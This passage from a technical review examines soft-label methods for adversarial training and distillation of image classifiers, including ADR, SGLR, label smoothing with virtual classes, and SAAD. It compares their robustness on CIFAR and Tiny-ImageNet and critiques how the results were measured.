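| Stage | Teacher's logits | Teacher's output | αᵢ | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, teacher wrong | (1, 2, −1) | (0.34, 0.51, 0.15) | 0.53 | (0.65, 0.27, 0.08) |
| End, teacher right | (6, 4, 1) | (0.69, 0.25, 0.06) | 0.95 | (0.71, 0.24, 0.05) |
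| End, teacher wrong | (4, 6, 1) | (0.25, 0.69, 0.06) | 0.51 | (0.62, 0.35, 0.03) |
| End, teacher confidently wrong | (0, 8, 0) | (0.02, 0.96, 0.02) | 0.003 | (0.997, 0.003, 0.000) |

In the third row, the uncorrected target would give dog 0.66 and cat 0.29. If the annotator was wrong and the image really shows a dog, the target in the last row reinforces the mistake, because ADR's target moves closer to the one-hot label the more confidently the teacher predicts another class. ADR therefore protects the student from the teacher's errors but cannot correct annotation errors.

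ADR can correct a label that was too certain before the attack. Its teacher receives only the clean image, so ADR does not correct the label shift caused by the attack, even though that shift is part of its motivation.

Because the teacher is a recent copy of the student, the softening compounds. With batches of 128, the average mainly covers the last 200 steps, about half an epoch. The student learns a softened target, the teacher comes to resemble the student, and ADR softens its output again. In a two-class problem where the student matches the target and the teacher matches the student, the probability p of the annotated class must satisfy

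p = α p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)] + 1 − α

The solution is 0.71 with the starting settings and 0.55 with the final ones. Real training may not reach these values, but Wu and colleagues found higher entropy in ADR networks than in networks trained on one-hot labels.

### How much ADR improves robustness

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint for ResNet-18, with the gap between the best and last checkpoints in brackets.

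| Dataset | Training method | One-hot label | ADR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 48.81% (5.62) | 50.38% (3.20) |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 50.10% (1.93) | 51.02% (0.62) |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 24.95% (5.29) | 26.87% (2.64) |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 24.71% (0.93) | 26.42% (1.27) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | PGD | 18.06% (2.20) | 19.46% (0.63) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | TRADES | 17.35% (0.95) | 19.17% (0.31) |

ADR improved the best checkpoint in every row, so it did more than early stopping would have. On CIFAR-10 with PGD training, its gain of 1.57 points is close to the 1.70 that Dong and colleagues got from fitted fixed weights, but their gap was only 0.25 points. One likely reason is that their teacher came from an earlier run and stayed fixed, whereas ADR's teacher changes with the student and overfits too. In five repeated runs, ADR raised accuracy under 100-step PGD from 52.60% to 54.91%, with standard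 deviations below 0.2 points.

ADR's teacher is a weight-averaged network that is ready to use, which is part of the method's appeal. Weight averaging improves robustness by itself, so a fair test of ADR's labels compares weight-averaged models trained with and without them. The next table makes that comparison.

| Dataset | Network | AutoAttack, one-hot | AutoAttack, ADR | Change in clean accuracy |
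|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 49.93% | 50.85% | −0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-10 | 53.97% | 54.10% | −0.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 26.27% | 27.51% | +4.76 |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-34-10 | 30.22% | 30.46% | −2.62 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 19.30% | 20.23% | −0.55 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | WRN-34-10 | 22.77% | 23.01% | −2.18 |

The labels added about a point of robust accuracy on the small network and at most a quarter of a point on the large one, where clean accuracy also fell. Wu and colleagues reused the ResNet-18 settings for the large network to save computation, so better settings might exist. Adding ADR to TRADES with weight averaging and adversarial weight perturbation lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51.25% to 50.59%. They attribute this drop to TRADES already using a soft label.

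The ADR paper compares ADR's 28.50% on CIFAR-100 with 26.70% for RSLAD, but the higher figure includes weight averaging and weight perturbation. ADR alone reached 26.87%, about the same as RSLAD, without a separately trained teacher. ADR also adds little training time. Its one extra forward pass per batch lengthened a ResNet-18 epoch on CIFAR-10 from 81 to 83 seconds.

In a search over fixed values of α and T, robust accuracy was best at a moderately high α, while clean accuracy was best at a lower α with T = 3. Changing both during training improved robustness further. The best settings differed between datasets, which Wu and colleagues list as a limitation.

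They also plotted the loss around a few CIFAR-10 images and found that it changed more slowly with the pixels for the ADR network than for the one-hot network. If the plots use the one-hot loss, they suggest that ADR also made the logits change more slowly, because a less confident network should have a steeper one-hot loss when its logits change at the same rate. This only weakly supports the claim that softer targets make a model less sensitive to its input, because the plots cover only a few images and do not compare slope with margin.

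### How SGLR updates its labels

Li and colleagues average predictions instead of weights. In the notation used here, the soft label for an image at update n is

qₙ = μqₙ₋₁ + (1 − μ)[c p(x) + (1 − c)p(x′)]

and the target is αqₙ + (1 − α)y. The number μ sets how slowly the average changes, and c is the share given to the student's output on the clean image. Li and colleagues chose an average because the network's wrong predictions became more confident late in training. Averaging keeps some influence from the better-calibrated middle of the run.

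The gradient on the student's logits at x′ shows what this does:

p − t = (1 − α)(p − y) + α(p − qₙ)

The first part is the one-hot gradient at reduced strength, and the second pulls the student back towards its earlier predictions. If the average comes to match the student's current predictions, the second part vanishes, and the remaining gradient is zero only at the one-hot label. At T = 1, SGLR therefore slows the growth of the logit margin but, unlike a fixed teacher, does not set a lasting finite optimum. A temperature above 1 restores a finite optimum.

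The theoretical case for SGLR concerns memorisation. Li and colleagues split the expected cross-entropy into three parts:

label entropy + KL divergence from the true distribution − information in the weights

The information in the weights is how much the weights store about the particular labels in the training set. A network can lower its training loss by storing more, even if what it stores is noise. In adversarial training on CIFAR-10, an estimate of this information, the size of the loss gradient, and the gap between training and test accuracy all rose after the first learning rate cut. Other researchers had seen similar gradient growth in ordinary training with many wrong labels. The timing fits the label-noise explanation of robust overfitting but does not prove it, because the learning rate changed at the same time.

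Li and colleagues then prove that some mixture of the label distribution and a uniform distribution contains no more information than the original labels, up to a constant. The theorem is trivially true if the mixture includes none of the uniform distribution. It also covers label smoothing rather than SGLR, whose soft labels come from the student.

### SGLR against label smoothing and other soft labels

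The table gives 2024 results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Temporal ensembling also uses the network's past predictions, but it adds a separate penalty when new predictions differ from them.

| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD, best | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot labels | 80.7% | 50.7% | 47.7% | 40.2% |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.2 | 82.2% | 53.7% | 48.4% | 44.6% |
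| Fitted mixture of Dong and colleagues | 82.9% | 54.6% | 49.1% | 48.8% |
| Temporal ensembling | 82.4% | 55.8% | 50.6% | 49.6% |
| SGLR | 82.9% | 56.4% | 51.2% | 50.2% |

SGLR beat label smoothing by 2.8 points under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint, so using the network's own predictions improved robustness more than uniform smoothing did. It beat temporal ensembling by only 0.6 points. SGLR's gain over one-hot labels was exaggerated under PGD, at 5.7 points compared with 3.5 under AutoAttack. On adversarial examples transferred from a ResNet-34, SGLR scored 64.0% and one-hot training 63.9%, so SGLR gave no benefit against that weaker attack.

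On CIFAR-100, SGLR raised the best AutoAttack accuracy from 22.7% to 27.5% and cut the gap between checkpoints from 4.6 to 0.8 points. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 49.0% to 50.7%.

Li and colleagues also varied α and the temperature. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| T | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.4%, 43.7% | 83.5%, 54.9% | 82.8%, 54.2% | 78.5%, 52.7% | 69.1%, 48.3% |
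| 1.5 | 83.2%, 45.7% | 82.9%, 55.9% | 83.1%, 53.2% | 80.6%, 50.4% | 74.5%, 49.8% |
| 2 | 82.9%, 45.8% | 84.4%, 53.9% | 83.9%, 52.0% | 78.5%, 50.9% | 75.6%, 47.8% |

At α = 0 the target is the one-hot label at any temperature T, so the three results in that column should differ only by chance. Their robust accuracies span 2.1 points, which is more than SGLR's lead over temporal ensembling and enough to make the comparison between temperatures unreliable.

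The effect of α is much larger. Clean accuracy barely changed between α = 0.2 and 0.4, then fell by 2.5 to 5.4 points at 0.6. A soft label can override the annotated class only when α is above 0.5, and SGLR has no rule like ADR's to prevent this, so the student may have started to learn from its own mistakes. At α = 0.8, clean accuracy fell less with the higher temperatures, which shrink a wrong class's lead. A high α also weakens the one-hot part of the gradient, so slower learning could explain some of the fall.

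### Training with wrong annotations

To test resistance to label noise, Li and colleagues replaced 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels with random classes. With one-hot labels, training accuracy approached 100%, so the network had memorised the wrong labels, and its training accuracy exceeded its test accuracy by more than 50 points. With SGLR, training accuracy stayed below the share of labels left untouched, the gap almost disappeared, and test accuracy rose steadily. It is unclear from the description whether these runs used adversarial examples, and the caption of a related plot mentions standard training, so the results are better evidence about memorisation than about robustness.

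A second set of runs varied the noise rate. The table of results names no metric, but lower values appear to be better.

| Labels | 20% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 37.8 | 81.6 |
| Ordinary soft label | 35.5 | 80.4 |
| SGLR | 33.8 | 78.9 |

SGLR's advantage over one-hot labels shrank from 4.0 to 2.7 as the noise increased. Li and colleagues also plotted the networks' internal features at noise rates of 0%, 20%, 40% and 60%, and SGLR kept the classes in separate clusters at every rate.

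All of these experiments used symmetric noise, in which every class is equally likely to replace the true one. Asymmetric noise, which favours particular mistakes such as labelling dogs as cats, appears only in the theory. Li and colleagues also tested Gaussian noise and random pixels, which change the images rather than the labels. Neither caused overfitting even when very large, as in Dong and colleagues' Gaussian-noise experiment.

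According to the theorem, SGLR tolerates symmetric noise at any rate below 1 − 1/K, or 90% with ten classes. A loss tolerates noise in this sense if the best classifier for clean labels is also the best for noisy ones. The standard proof requires the loss, summed over every possible label, to be constant. Cross-entropy doesn't meet this condition because its sum grows without limit as the network becomes certain. The proof for SGLR drops a leftover term on the grounds that it is small, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem.

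### Lower confidence is not calibration

Li and colleagues measured ECE throughout adversarial training with one-hot labels. The network was better calibrated on clean images than a normally trained network, but its ECE on attacked images rose rapidly during training. The next table compares ECE for one-hot labels and SGLR under ten-step PGD and the gradient-free Square Attack.

| Training | PGD, best checkpoint | PGD, last | Square, best | Square, last |
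|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot labels | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| SGLR | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

SGLR prevented the late rise under both attacks, but its ECE at the best checkpoint under Square Attack was nearly three times that of one-hot training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that SGLR avoids overconfident predictions but "the model is still not well-calibrated". They add that measuring calibration over the whole dataset may hide errors on individual images.

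SGLR probably replaced overconfidence with underconfidence, at least on these images. ECE alone does not distinguish the two, but its change between attacks suggests which is present. Square Attack is weaker than PGD, so accuracy should be higher under it. Higher accuracy reduces the calibration error of an overconfident network, as happened with one-hot labels, and increases that of an underconfident one, as happened with SGLR.

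For example, suppose a network classifies 56 of 100 attacked images correctly and reports the same confidence for all of them. Its ECE is 0.39 at 95% confidence, zero at 56%, and 0.20 at 36%. Lowering confidence improves calibration until confidence equals accuracy, and worsens it after that. The predictions, and so the robust accuracy, are the same in all three cases.

In *Training Deep Neural Networks with Virtual Smoothing Classes* (2025), Zhou, Wei and colleagues tested this over a wide range of label smoothing, although only in standard training. The table gives the ECE they reported for two sizes of ResNeXt, a type of residual network.

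| α | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one-hot) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.105 |
| 0.1 | 0.088 | 0.201 | 0.060 |
| 0.2 | 0.172 | 0.296 | 0.087 |
| 0.4 | 0.347 | 0.411 | 0.128 |

On CIFAR-10, the network at α = 0.4 was 94.9% accurate, but its target assigned the correct class a probability of only 0.64. Its calibration worsened steadily as smoothing increased. On ImageNet, mild smoothing helped, but stronger smoothing was harmful.

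### Soft labels against one-hot labels in 2025

Zhou and colleagues propose a soft label that avoids this problem. They add extra outputs to the network, usually as many as there are real classes, and divide a share α of the target evenly among them. The annotated class gets the remaining 1 − α, and every other real class gets zero. After training, they discard the extra outputs and apply softmax to the real classes alone, so confidence can still approach 1. On CIFAR-10, again in standard training, ECE was at most 0.021 at every α they tried.

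They also compared this label with one-hot labels and label smoothing in adversarial training of WRN-34-10. They cut the learning rate only in the last ten epochs to prevent robust overfitting, so the gains should not come mainly from avoiding a late decline in robustness. Their version of AutoAttack targets more classes because the standard version overestimated the robustness of networks with extra outputs. On CIFAR-10, the standard version gave 54.72% and theirs gave 53.16%.

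| Dataset | Labels | Clean | Extended AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One-hot | 87.42% | 51.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | Label smoothing, α = 0.7 | 87.16% | 52.79% |
| CIFAR-10 | Extra classes, α = 0.9 | 87.37% | 53.16% |
| CIFAR-100 | One-hot | 62.85% | 28.13% |
| CIFAR-100 | Label smoothing, α = 0.6 | 62.21% | 28.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | Extra classes, α = 0.75 | 62.50% | 29.00% |

Softening the labels without a teacher gained 0.55 to 1.28 points and slightly lowered clean accuracy. None of these results has an error bar, and Zhou and colleagues picked the best α from a search. The gains are still similar to those ADR added to weight averaging on ResNet-18, and larger than those it added on WRN-34-10. The two studies used different training schedules, so the comparison is rough.

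## Teachers that are too confident

RobustBench lists far stronger networks than the teachers in most of the early distillation papers, but in their 2025 study of adversarial distillation, Lee and Chung found that these stronger networks often train weaker students. They distilled 15 robust networks into ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10. With RSLAD, which uses no ground-truth labels, the strongest teacher (73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack) produced a student with 44.07%, while a teacher with only 56.94% produced a student with 52.21%.

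Lee and Chung blame robust overfitting on the confidence of the teachers' outputs. To test this, they mixed one-hot labels into a good teacher's soft labels, and robust overfitting increased. This seems to conflict with the studies in which a small share of the one-hot label helped.

### Four teachers compared

For each teacher, Lee and Chung averaged the students' robust accuracy over six distillation methods. They call a teacher effective if this average is more than 3 points above the 46.46% that TRADES reaches without a teacher, and ineffective if it is more than 3 points below. The table shows the four teachers they studied most closely. The last two columns are explained below.

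| Teacher | Parameters | Teacher's AutoAttack accuracy | Students' average | Adversarial variance | Transferable images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10, trained with LTD (2021) | 46 million | 56.94% | above 49% | 0.0059 | 98.1% |
| WRN-70-16 (2021) | 267 million | 64.20% | above 49% | 0.0267 | 67.7% |
| WRN-94-16 (2024) | 366 million | 73.71% | about 43% | 0.0834 | 19.9% |
| WRN-28-10 (2021) | 36 million | 63.38% | about 42% | 0.3058 | 14.9% |

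The WRN-70-16 is a much better teacher than the WRN-28-10, even though it has seven times as many parameters and the two are almost equally robust. Zi and colleagues had seen students stop improving once the teacher became much larger than the student. The usual explanation, that a small network cannot copy a very large one, cannot fully account for the difference between these two teachers.

The confidence of the teachers' outputs better separates the effective teachers from the ineffective ones. Lee and Chung altered training images to attack the students, then gave those images to the teachers. The ineffective teachers' outputs had low entropy, with nearly all the probability on one class, usually the correct one. The effective teachers spread their probability more widely and could still classify the images correctly. The LTD network had learned from softened outputs, which may be why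 its own outputs are less confident.

The students of ineffective teachers also showed strong robust overfitting. The student of the WRN-94-16 teacher lost 5.44 points of accuracy under 20-step PGD between its best checkpoint and the end of training, while the students of effective teachers lost little.

This overfitting may explain most of the puzzle. The accuracies seem to come from the end of training, since one-hot training scores only 40.85%, close to the 41.42% that Dong and colleagues measured at their last checkpoint. The WRN-94-16's student finished at 47.17% under PGD, so its peak was probably near 52.6%. A student of a larger LTD network finished at 54.68%, so early stopping would probably have cut the difference between the two students from about 7.5 points to about 2.

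### Bias and variance under attack

To connect confident teachers with overfitting, Lee and Chung measure how much a student's output depends on the particular images it trained on. Suppose a researcher trains several students in the same way on different samples of the data, then attacks each of them on the same test image. Let p be one student's output on its attacked image. The students' combined output is a normalised geometric mean,

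p̄ₖ = exp(average of log pₖ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The average loss then splits into three parts:

average CE(y, p) = H(y) + KL(y‖p̄) + average KL(p̄‖p)

The first part is the label's own entropy, which is zero for a one-hot label. The second is the adversarial bias, the error of the combined output. The third is the adversarial variance, which measures how much individual students differ from the combined output.

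The split works because the average of log(p̄ₖ/pₖ) is −log Z for every class. Weighting the classes by y or by p̄ therefore gives the same result, so the variance does not depend on the label. *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2021) applied this kind of decomposition to adversarial training, and Lee and Chung later extended it to students with a fixed teacher.

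For example, suppose two students output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7) on an image of the first class. Their combined output is (0.66, 0.34). The bias is −ln 0.66 ≈ 0.41 and the variance is 0.24, which add up to the students' average loss of 0.65.

To estimate the variance, Lee and Chung split the training set in half at random, distilled a student on each half, and averaged the divergence over attacked test images. They did this for two random splits. Using up to five splits barely changed the estimates. Dividing the data into five parts instead of two raised them by a factor of 1.9 to 2.8, but the order of the four teachers stayed the same.

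Lee and Chung attribute the rise to the smaller training sets, but part of it comes from how the spread is estimated. The spread is measured around the combined output of the same few students, so with N students the estimate is roughly (N − 1)/N of the true value. Going from two students to five raises that fraction from 0.5 to 0.8, which accounts for an increase of about 1.6 times. The values in the table are therefore useful for ranking teachers but not as absolute amounts.

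The variance also depends on how confident the students are. Suppose two students predict different classes, with outputs of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Their variance is 0.51. Halving all their logits gives (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), which lowers the variance to 0.14 without changing either student's predicted class. A softer target makes students less confident, so it should lower the variance even if they disagree just as often. Some of the link between confident teachers and high variance therefore comes from the measure itself. Robust overfitting does not have this problem, because it depends only on accuracy.

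Variance can also be the smaller part of the error. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) found that adversarial variance was low and that bias contributed most of the loss on attacked images. In the table above, the student taught by the WRN-28-10 had almost four times the variance of the student taught by the WRN-94-16, but their average accuracies differed by only about a point.

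### Adding true labels to a good teacher's output

Comparing the four teachers cannot isolate the effect of confidence, because the networks also differ in size, training data and method. Lee and Chung therefore took one effective teacher, the WRN-70-16, and changed only its soft labels. They mixed in increasing proportions of the one-hot label and trained a ResNet-18 student on each mixture.

Their formula uses the same mixed target, but their coefficient is the weight on the one-hot label rather than on the teacher, so it equals 1 − α. For example, a coefficient of 0.2 in their formula corresponds to α = 0.8.

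At α = 1, the student's adversarial variance was 0.0267. The variance rose with each decrease in α, and robust overfitting tended to rise with it. Lee and Chung conclude that more confident soft labels make the student less stable and that this instability causes overfitting.

This is the most direct evidence against mixing, but it has several limits:

- The experiment used one teacher, one student architecture and one dataset.
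- It varied the label's share but not the temperature. Lowering the temperature would also have made the target more confident, without adding any information from the labels. A comparison of the two would show whether confidence or the label itself does the damage.
- The outcomes were variance and the gap between the best and last checkpoints. A mixture can have a larger gap because its last checkpoint is worse or because its best checkpoint is better, so the gap alone does not identify the most robust student.
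- The low end of the range was predictable, since at α = 0 the student trains on one-hot labels, which are known to cause robust overfitting.

RSLAD also gives the teacher the clean image, so the one-hot label has fewer errors to correct than it would in AKD.

### Attacks that transfer to the teacher

Lee and Chung attribute the teacher's confident outputs to the teacher and student having different weaknesses. An attack on the student may barely change a strong teacher's output from what it was on the clean image.

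To identify these cases, they attack the student and the teacher separately. An image is a transferable adversarial sample if the student's perturbation moves the teacher's output at least as close to its output under its own attack as to its clean output. With q for the teacher's output, xₛ for the image that attacks the student, and xₜ for the one that attacks the teacher, the condition is

KL(q(xₛ)‖q(x)) ≥ KL(q(xₛ)‖q(xₜ))

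Suppose the teacher outputs (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) on the clean image and (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) under its own attack. If the student's perturbation changes the output to (0.70, 0.25, 0.05), the divergence is 0.15 from the clean output and 0.09 from the output under the teacher's own attack, so the image is transferable. If the perturbation changes the output only to (0.85, 0.12, 0.03), the divergences are 0.01 and 0.28, so the image is not transferable. The teacher classifies the image correctly in both cases. Transferable therefore means only that the teacher's soft label reflects the attack, even if the attack doesn't fool the teacher.

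Nearly all training images met this condition with the LTD teacher, compared with fewer than one in five with either ineffective teacher. To see how each kind of image affects training, Lee and Chung trained a student of the WRN-94-16 on all 50,000 images for 90 epochs, then split the images by whether they met the condition and continued training on only one group.

| Images after epoch 90 | Number | Clean | AutoAttack |
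|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 84.28% | 44.42% |
| Not transferable | 45,161 | 83.93% | 43.05% |
| Transferable | 4,839 | 80.70% | 44.00% |

The transferable images made up less than a tenth of the data, yet training on them alone gave higher robust accuracy than training on all the rest. Variance and robust overfitting were also lower, even though smaller training sets usually increase overfitting.

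The experiment still does not separate the effect of transferability from that of entropy, because the teacher's outputs on transferable images were also less confident. Lee and Chung leave open why strong networks become such confident teachers. Their 2026 theory concerns the related problem of training examples that the student cannot learn robustly.

### SAAD: weighting images by the teacher's entropy

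Sample-wise Adaptive Adversarial Distillation (SAAD) leaves the soft labels unchanged and weights each image by the entropy of the teacher's output on the attacked version. A teacher output of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.90, and (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has 0.11, so the first image counts about eight times as much.

Entropy serves as a proxy for transferability because checking the condition directly would require a separate attack on the teacher. Lee and Chung support the substitution with a lower bound of H(q(xₛ)) + log m on the difference between the two divergences, where m is the smallest probability in the teacher's output under its own attack. They warn that the bound is of no use when m is close to zero, but it is never positive for any value of m, because with C classes the entropy is at most log C and m is at most 1/C. The bound therefore cannot show that any image is strictly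 closer to the transferable side.

The measurements are better evidence. The WRN-28-10 teacher's entropy was higher on a randomly chosen transferable image than on a randomly chosen non-transferable one about 77% of the time. SAAD, which weights by the teacher's entropy on the attacked image, reached 50.35% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 47.85% when the weights used entropy on the clean image.

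SAAD builds on two earlier distillation methods, AdaAD and IGDM. AdaAD trains the student to match the teacher on attacked images and chooses attacks that make the two networks disagree. IGDM, which is the stronger of the two in most of these tests, adds a term that matches how the student's and teacher's outputs change between nearby images. The SAAD loss doesn't use one-hot labels. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy with ineffective teachers, averaged over three runs.

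| Dataset and student | Teacher | One-hot | TRADES | AKD | IGDM | SAAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | WRN-94-16 | 40.85% | 46.46% | 41.79% | 44.94% | 50.34% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | WRN-28-10 | 40.85% | 46.46% | 40.95% | 44.76% | 50.35% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | WRN-94-16 | 41.54% | 46.50% | 41.03% | 43.57% | 49.88% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | WRN-28-10 | 41.54% | 46.50% | 41.55% | 44.83% | 48.29% |
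| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | WRN-70-16 (2023) | 18.66% | 22.32% | 20.61% | 24.81% | 27.58% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, PreActResNet-18 | WRN-28-10 (2023) | 10.91% | 13.33% | 17.73% | 22.52% | 23.42% |

SAAD was the most robust in every row, with standard deviations of at most 0.23 points. With the WRN-94-16 teacher on CIFAR-10, SAAD's late drop in PGD accuracy was 0.93 points, compared with 5.44 for RSLAD, and the variance fell from 0.0834 to 0.0385.

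Only part of this comes from the weighting, because SAAD also averages the student's weights from epoch 95 and the other methods in the table do not. When Lee and Chung added weight averaging to every method with the WRN-28-10 teacher, IGDM rose to 48.18% and AKD to 46.04%. SAAD's lead over IGDM shrank from 5.59 to 2.17 points.

Even with SAAD, the strongest teacher was not the best choice. With a WRN-34-20 teacher trained by LTD, which has 57.71% robust accuracy, SAAD reached 52.69% and IGDM 52.55%, both higher than SAAD's results with either confident teacher. When a less confident teacher is available, choosing it matters more than the weighting. Lee and Chung argue, however, that people rarely know in advance which kind of teacher they have and often cannot choose.

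A variant, SAAD-C, also trains the student to match the teacher on clean images, mainly those with low weights. With the WRN-28-10 teacher, this raised clean accuracy from 83.69% to 86.39% and lowered robust accuracy from 50.35% to 49.72%. Increasing the strength of the added term by half cut robust accuracy to 42.65%.

### Does correcting the teacher help?

SAAD gives the most weight to the images on which the teacher is least certain, and those could be the images it gets wrong. But even among the fifth of attacked training images on which they were least certain, the two confident teachers classified more than 94% correctly. Over all the attacked training images, the WRN-94-16 classified 98.73% correctly and the WRN-28-10 classified 99.39% correctly.

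Lee and Chung then corrected the remaining errors with label swapping, a technique from *Dynamic Guidance Adversarial Distillation with Enhanced Teacher Knowledge*. When the teacher gives a wrong class the highest probability, label swapping exchanges that probability with the annotated class's. An output of (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) for an image of the first class becomes (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Adding label swapping to SAAD raised clean accuracy from 83.69% to 83.86% and lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 50.35% to 50.07%. Lee and Chung concluded that explicit correction helps little.

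That conclusion is sound for these teachers, which made few mistakes. The WRN-28-10 was wrong on about 0.6% of the attacked images in the earlier check, so swapping could have changed only a small part of the training targets. The images also came from the training set, where teachers make fewer mistakes than on new images. The result does not apply to a standard teacher that receives attacked images, because such a teacher is wrong much more often.

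Swapping is useful here because it leaves the target's entropy unchanged. Mixing in the one-hot label can also correct a wrong target, but it sharpens every target whose top class was already right. With a reliable robust teacher, adding the one-hot label must therefore mainly sharpen the targets.

### When a small share of the label still helps

Sharpening can lower the bias while it raises the variance. If soft labels give the correct class too little probability, the student learns to be underconfident on every image, and adding some of the one-hot label reduces that error. Whether the student improves depends on which change is larger, and a small weight on the one-hot label adds fairly little variance. For a teacher that outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), a teacher weight of α = 0.8 lowers the target's entropy only from 0.90 to 0.81, while α = 0.5 lowers it to 0.61.

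Dong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results fit this account. Robust overfitting was almost absent at α = 0.8 and grew as the one-hot label got more weight. The temperature also varied, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of α, but the trend agrees with the blending experiment.

Training conditions also differed. The WideResNet student that gained 0.68 points at α = 0.8 trained with weight averaging and synthetic images, and the ResNet-18 students in the same 2022 study trained for only 50 epochs. Lee and Chung trained their RSLAD students for 200 epochs without weight averaging, so overfitting could more easily have cancelled any benefit from the label.

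Their comparison of existing methods is a rough check on whether mixing helps. ARD uses only the teacher's output in its training loss, while AKD mixes in the label. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the two finished within 0.3 points of each other with every teacher. On Tiny-ImageNet, AKD was 2.17 points lower. AKD also shows the teacher a different image, so the label may not explain the difference, but these results don't suggest a reliable gain from mixing when training runs to the end.

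When the teacher is very confident, the target stays nearly one-hot at any α. For example, if the teacher outputs (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), α = 0.8 changes the target only to (0.984, 0.008, 0.008). Softening such a teacher's outputs requires a higher temperature.

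## Training examples the student cannot learn robustly

How badly a student overfits can depend on which checkpoint of a network teaches it. Lee and Chung (2026) adversarially trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs, then used two of its checkpoints to teach new ResNet-18 students. The checkpoint with the highest robust test accuracy suppressed robust overfitting in its student, while the last checkpoint made it worse. Architecture and training data can't explain the difference, because they were the same for both teachers.

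Lee and Chung attribute this result, and the failures of much stronger teachers, to training images that the student cannot learn to classify robustly. If the teacher is confident about those images, the student can match its predictions only by memorising them.

### Finding the unlearnable images

For each architecture, Lee and Chung trained 60 models on CIFAR-10, using ten random seeds for each of six methods: PGD training, TRADES, and ARD with each of the four teachers from their 2025 study. They selected each model from the epoch with its highest robust test accuracy and attacked the 50,000 training images with ten-step PGD. An image counts as unlearnable if all 60 models misclassify it, and as learnable if all 60 classify it correctly. The last two columns give the number of unlearnable images under two of the methods alone.

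| Architecture | Unlearnable | Learnable | Unlearnable, PGD training | Unlearnable, LTD teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 19,385 | 13,898 | 11,926 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 | 8,360 | 10,464 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 | 2,816 | 9,744 |
| WRN-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 | 2,608 | 9,682 |

The first two WRN-34-10 figures also appear in the study's CIFAR-100 results, so one of the tables may contain a copying error. ResNet-18 had 6,867 unlearnable images on CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, a similar network had 25,391 unlearnable images out of 100,000, a count based on 30 models.

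Lee and Chung conclude that larger networks can represent robust features that smaller ones cannot. The last two columns make this less certain. From the smallest network to the largest, the number of training images not learned robustly falls by 81% with PGD training but by only 19% with the LTD teacher. Large networks may classify the extra images by memorising them, which a less confident teacher discourages. Or the LTD teacher may be so uncertain about these images that its students never learn them. Accuracy on training images is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

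*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ranked CIFAR-10 images by how often a network misclassified them during training. Robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images reached up to 100% when they were in the training set, but was 0% when they were left out. Accuracy stayed high on the easiest 5,000 even when they were left out. The paper's main experiments use a large network, WRN-28-10, so the drop on the hardest images suggests that large networks memorise at least some of what they appear to learn.

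### A student that cannot see one feature

The theory in the 2026 study uses a simplified two-class problem with labels y = +1 and y = −1. Each image consists of several patches, each a vector of d numbers. One patch carries the signal and the rest contain random noise. The signal patch is s·y·u in a learnable image and s·y·v in an unlearnable one, where s is the signal's strength and u and v are perpendicular directions.

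The student is a two-layer network with weight vectors w₁, …, wₘ, called filters. Its output is

f(X) = Σᵣ Σₚ ⟨wᵣ, xₚ⟩³

where ⟨wᵣ, xₚ⟩ is the filter's response to patch p. A positive output predicts the class +1. Lee and Chung represent the student's limited capacity by keeping every filter perpendicular to v, so the signal in an unlearnable image never affects the output.

The paper compares two robust teachers that both classify learnable images correctly with high confidence. On unlearnable images, the uncertain teacher gives each class a probability of 0.5, while the confident teacher uses v and strongly favours the correct class. The paper calls the uncertain one the Good Teacher and the confident one the Bad Teacher, although the Bad Teacher is the better classifier.

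According to two theorems, a student that trains for long enough learns u in all four cases, but its robustness on new learnable images differs between cases.

| Target | Unlearnable training images | Memorises noise | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot label | None | No | Approaches 0 |
| One-hot label | A few | Yes | At least about 1/2 |
| Uncertain teacher | A few | No | Approaches 0 |
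| Confident teacher | A few | Yes | At least about 1/2 |

With two equally common classes, an error of 1/2 is no better than guessing. The results hold with high probability. The result for the uncertain teacher also holds only up to a limit on training time, which is longer than memorisation takes in the other cases.

### How a confident target leads to memorised noise

At first, the gradient from every learnable image moves the filters towards u. Once the student has learned u, it classifies those images confidently and their gradients shrink.

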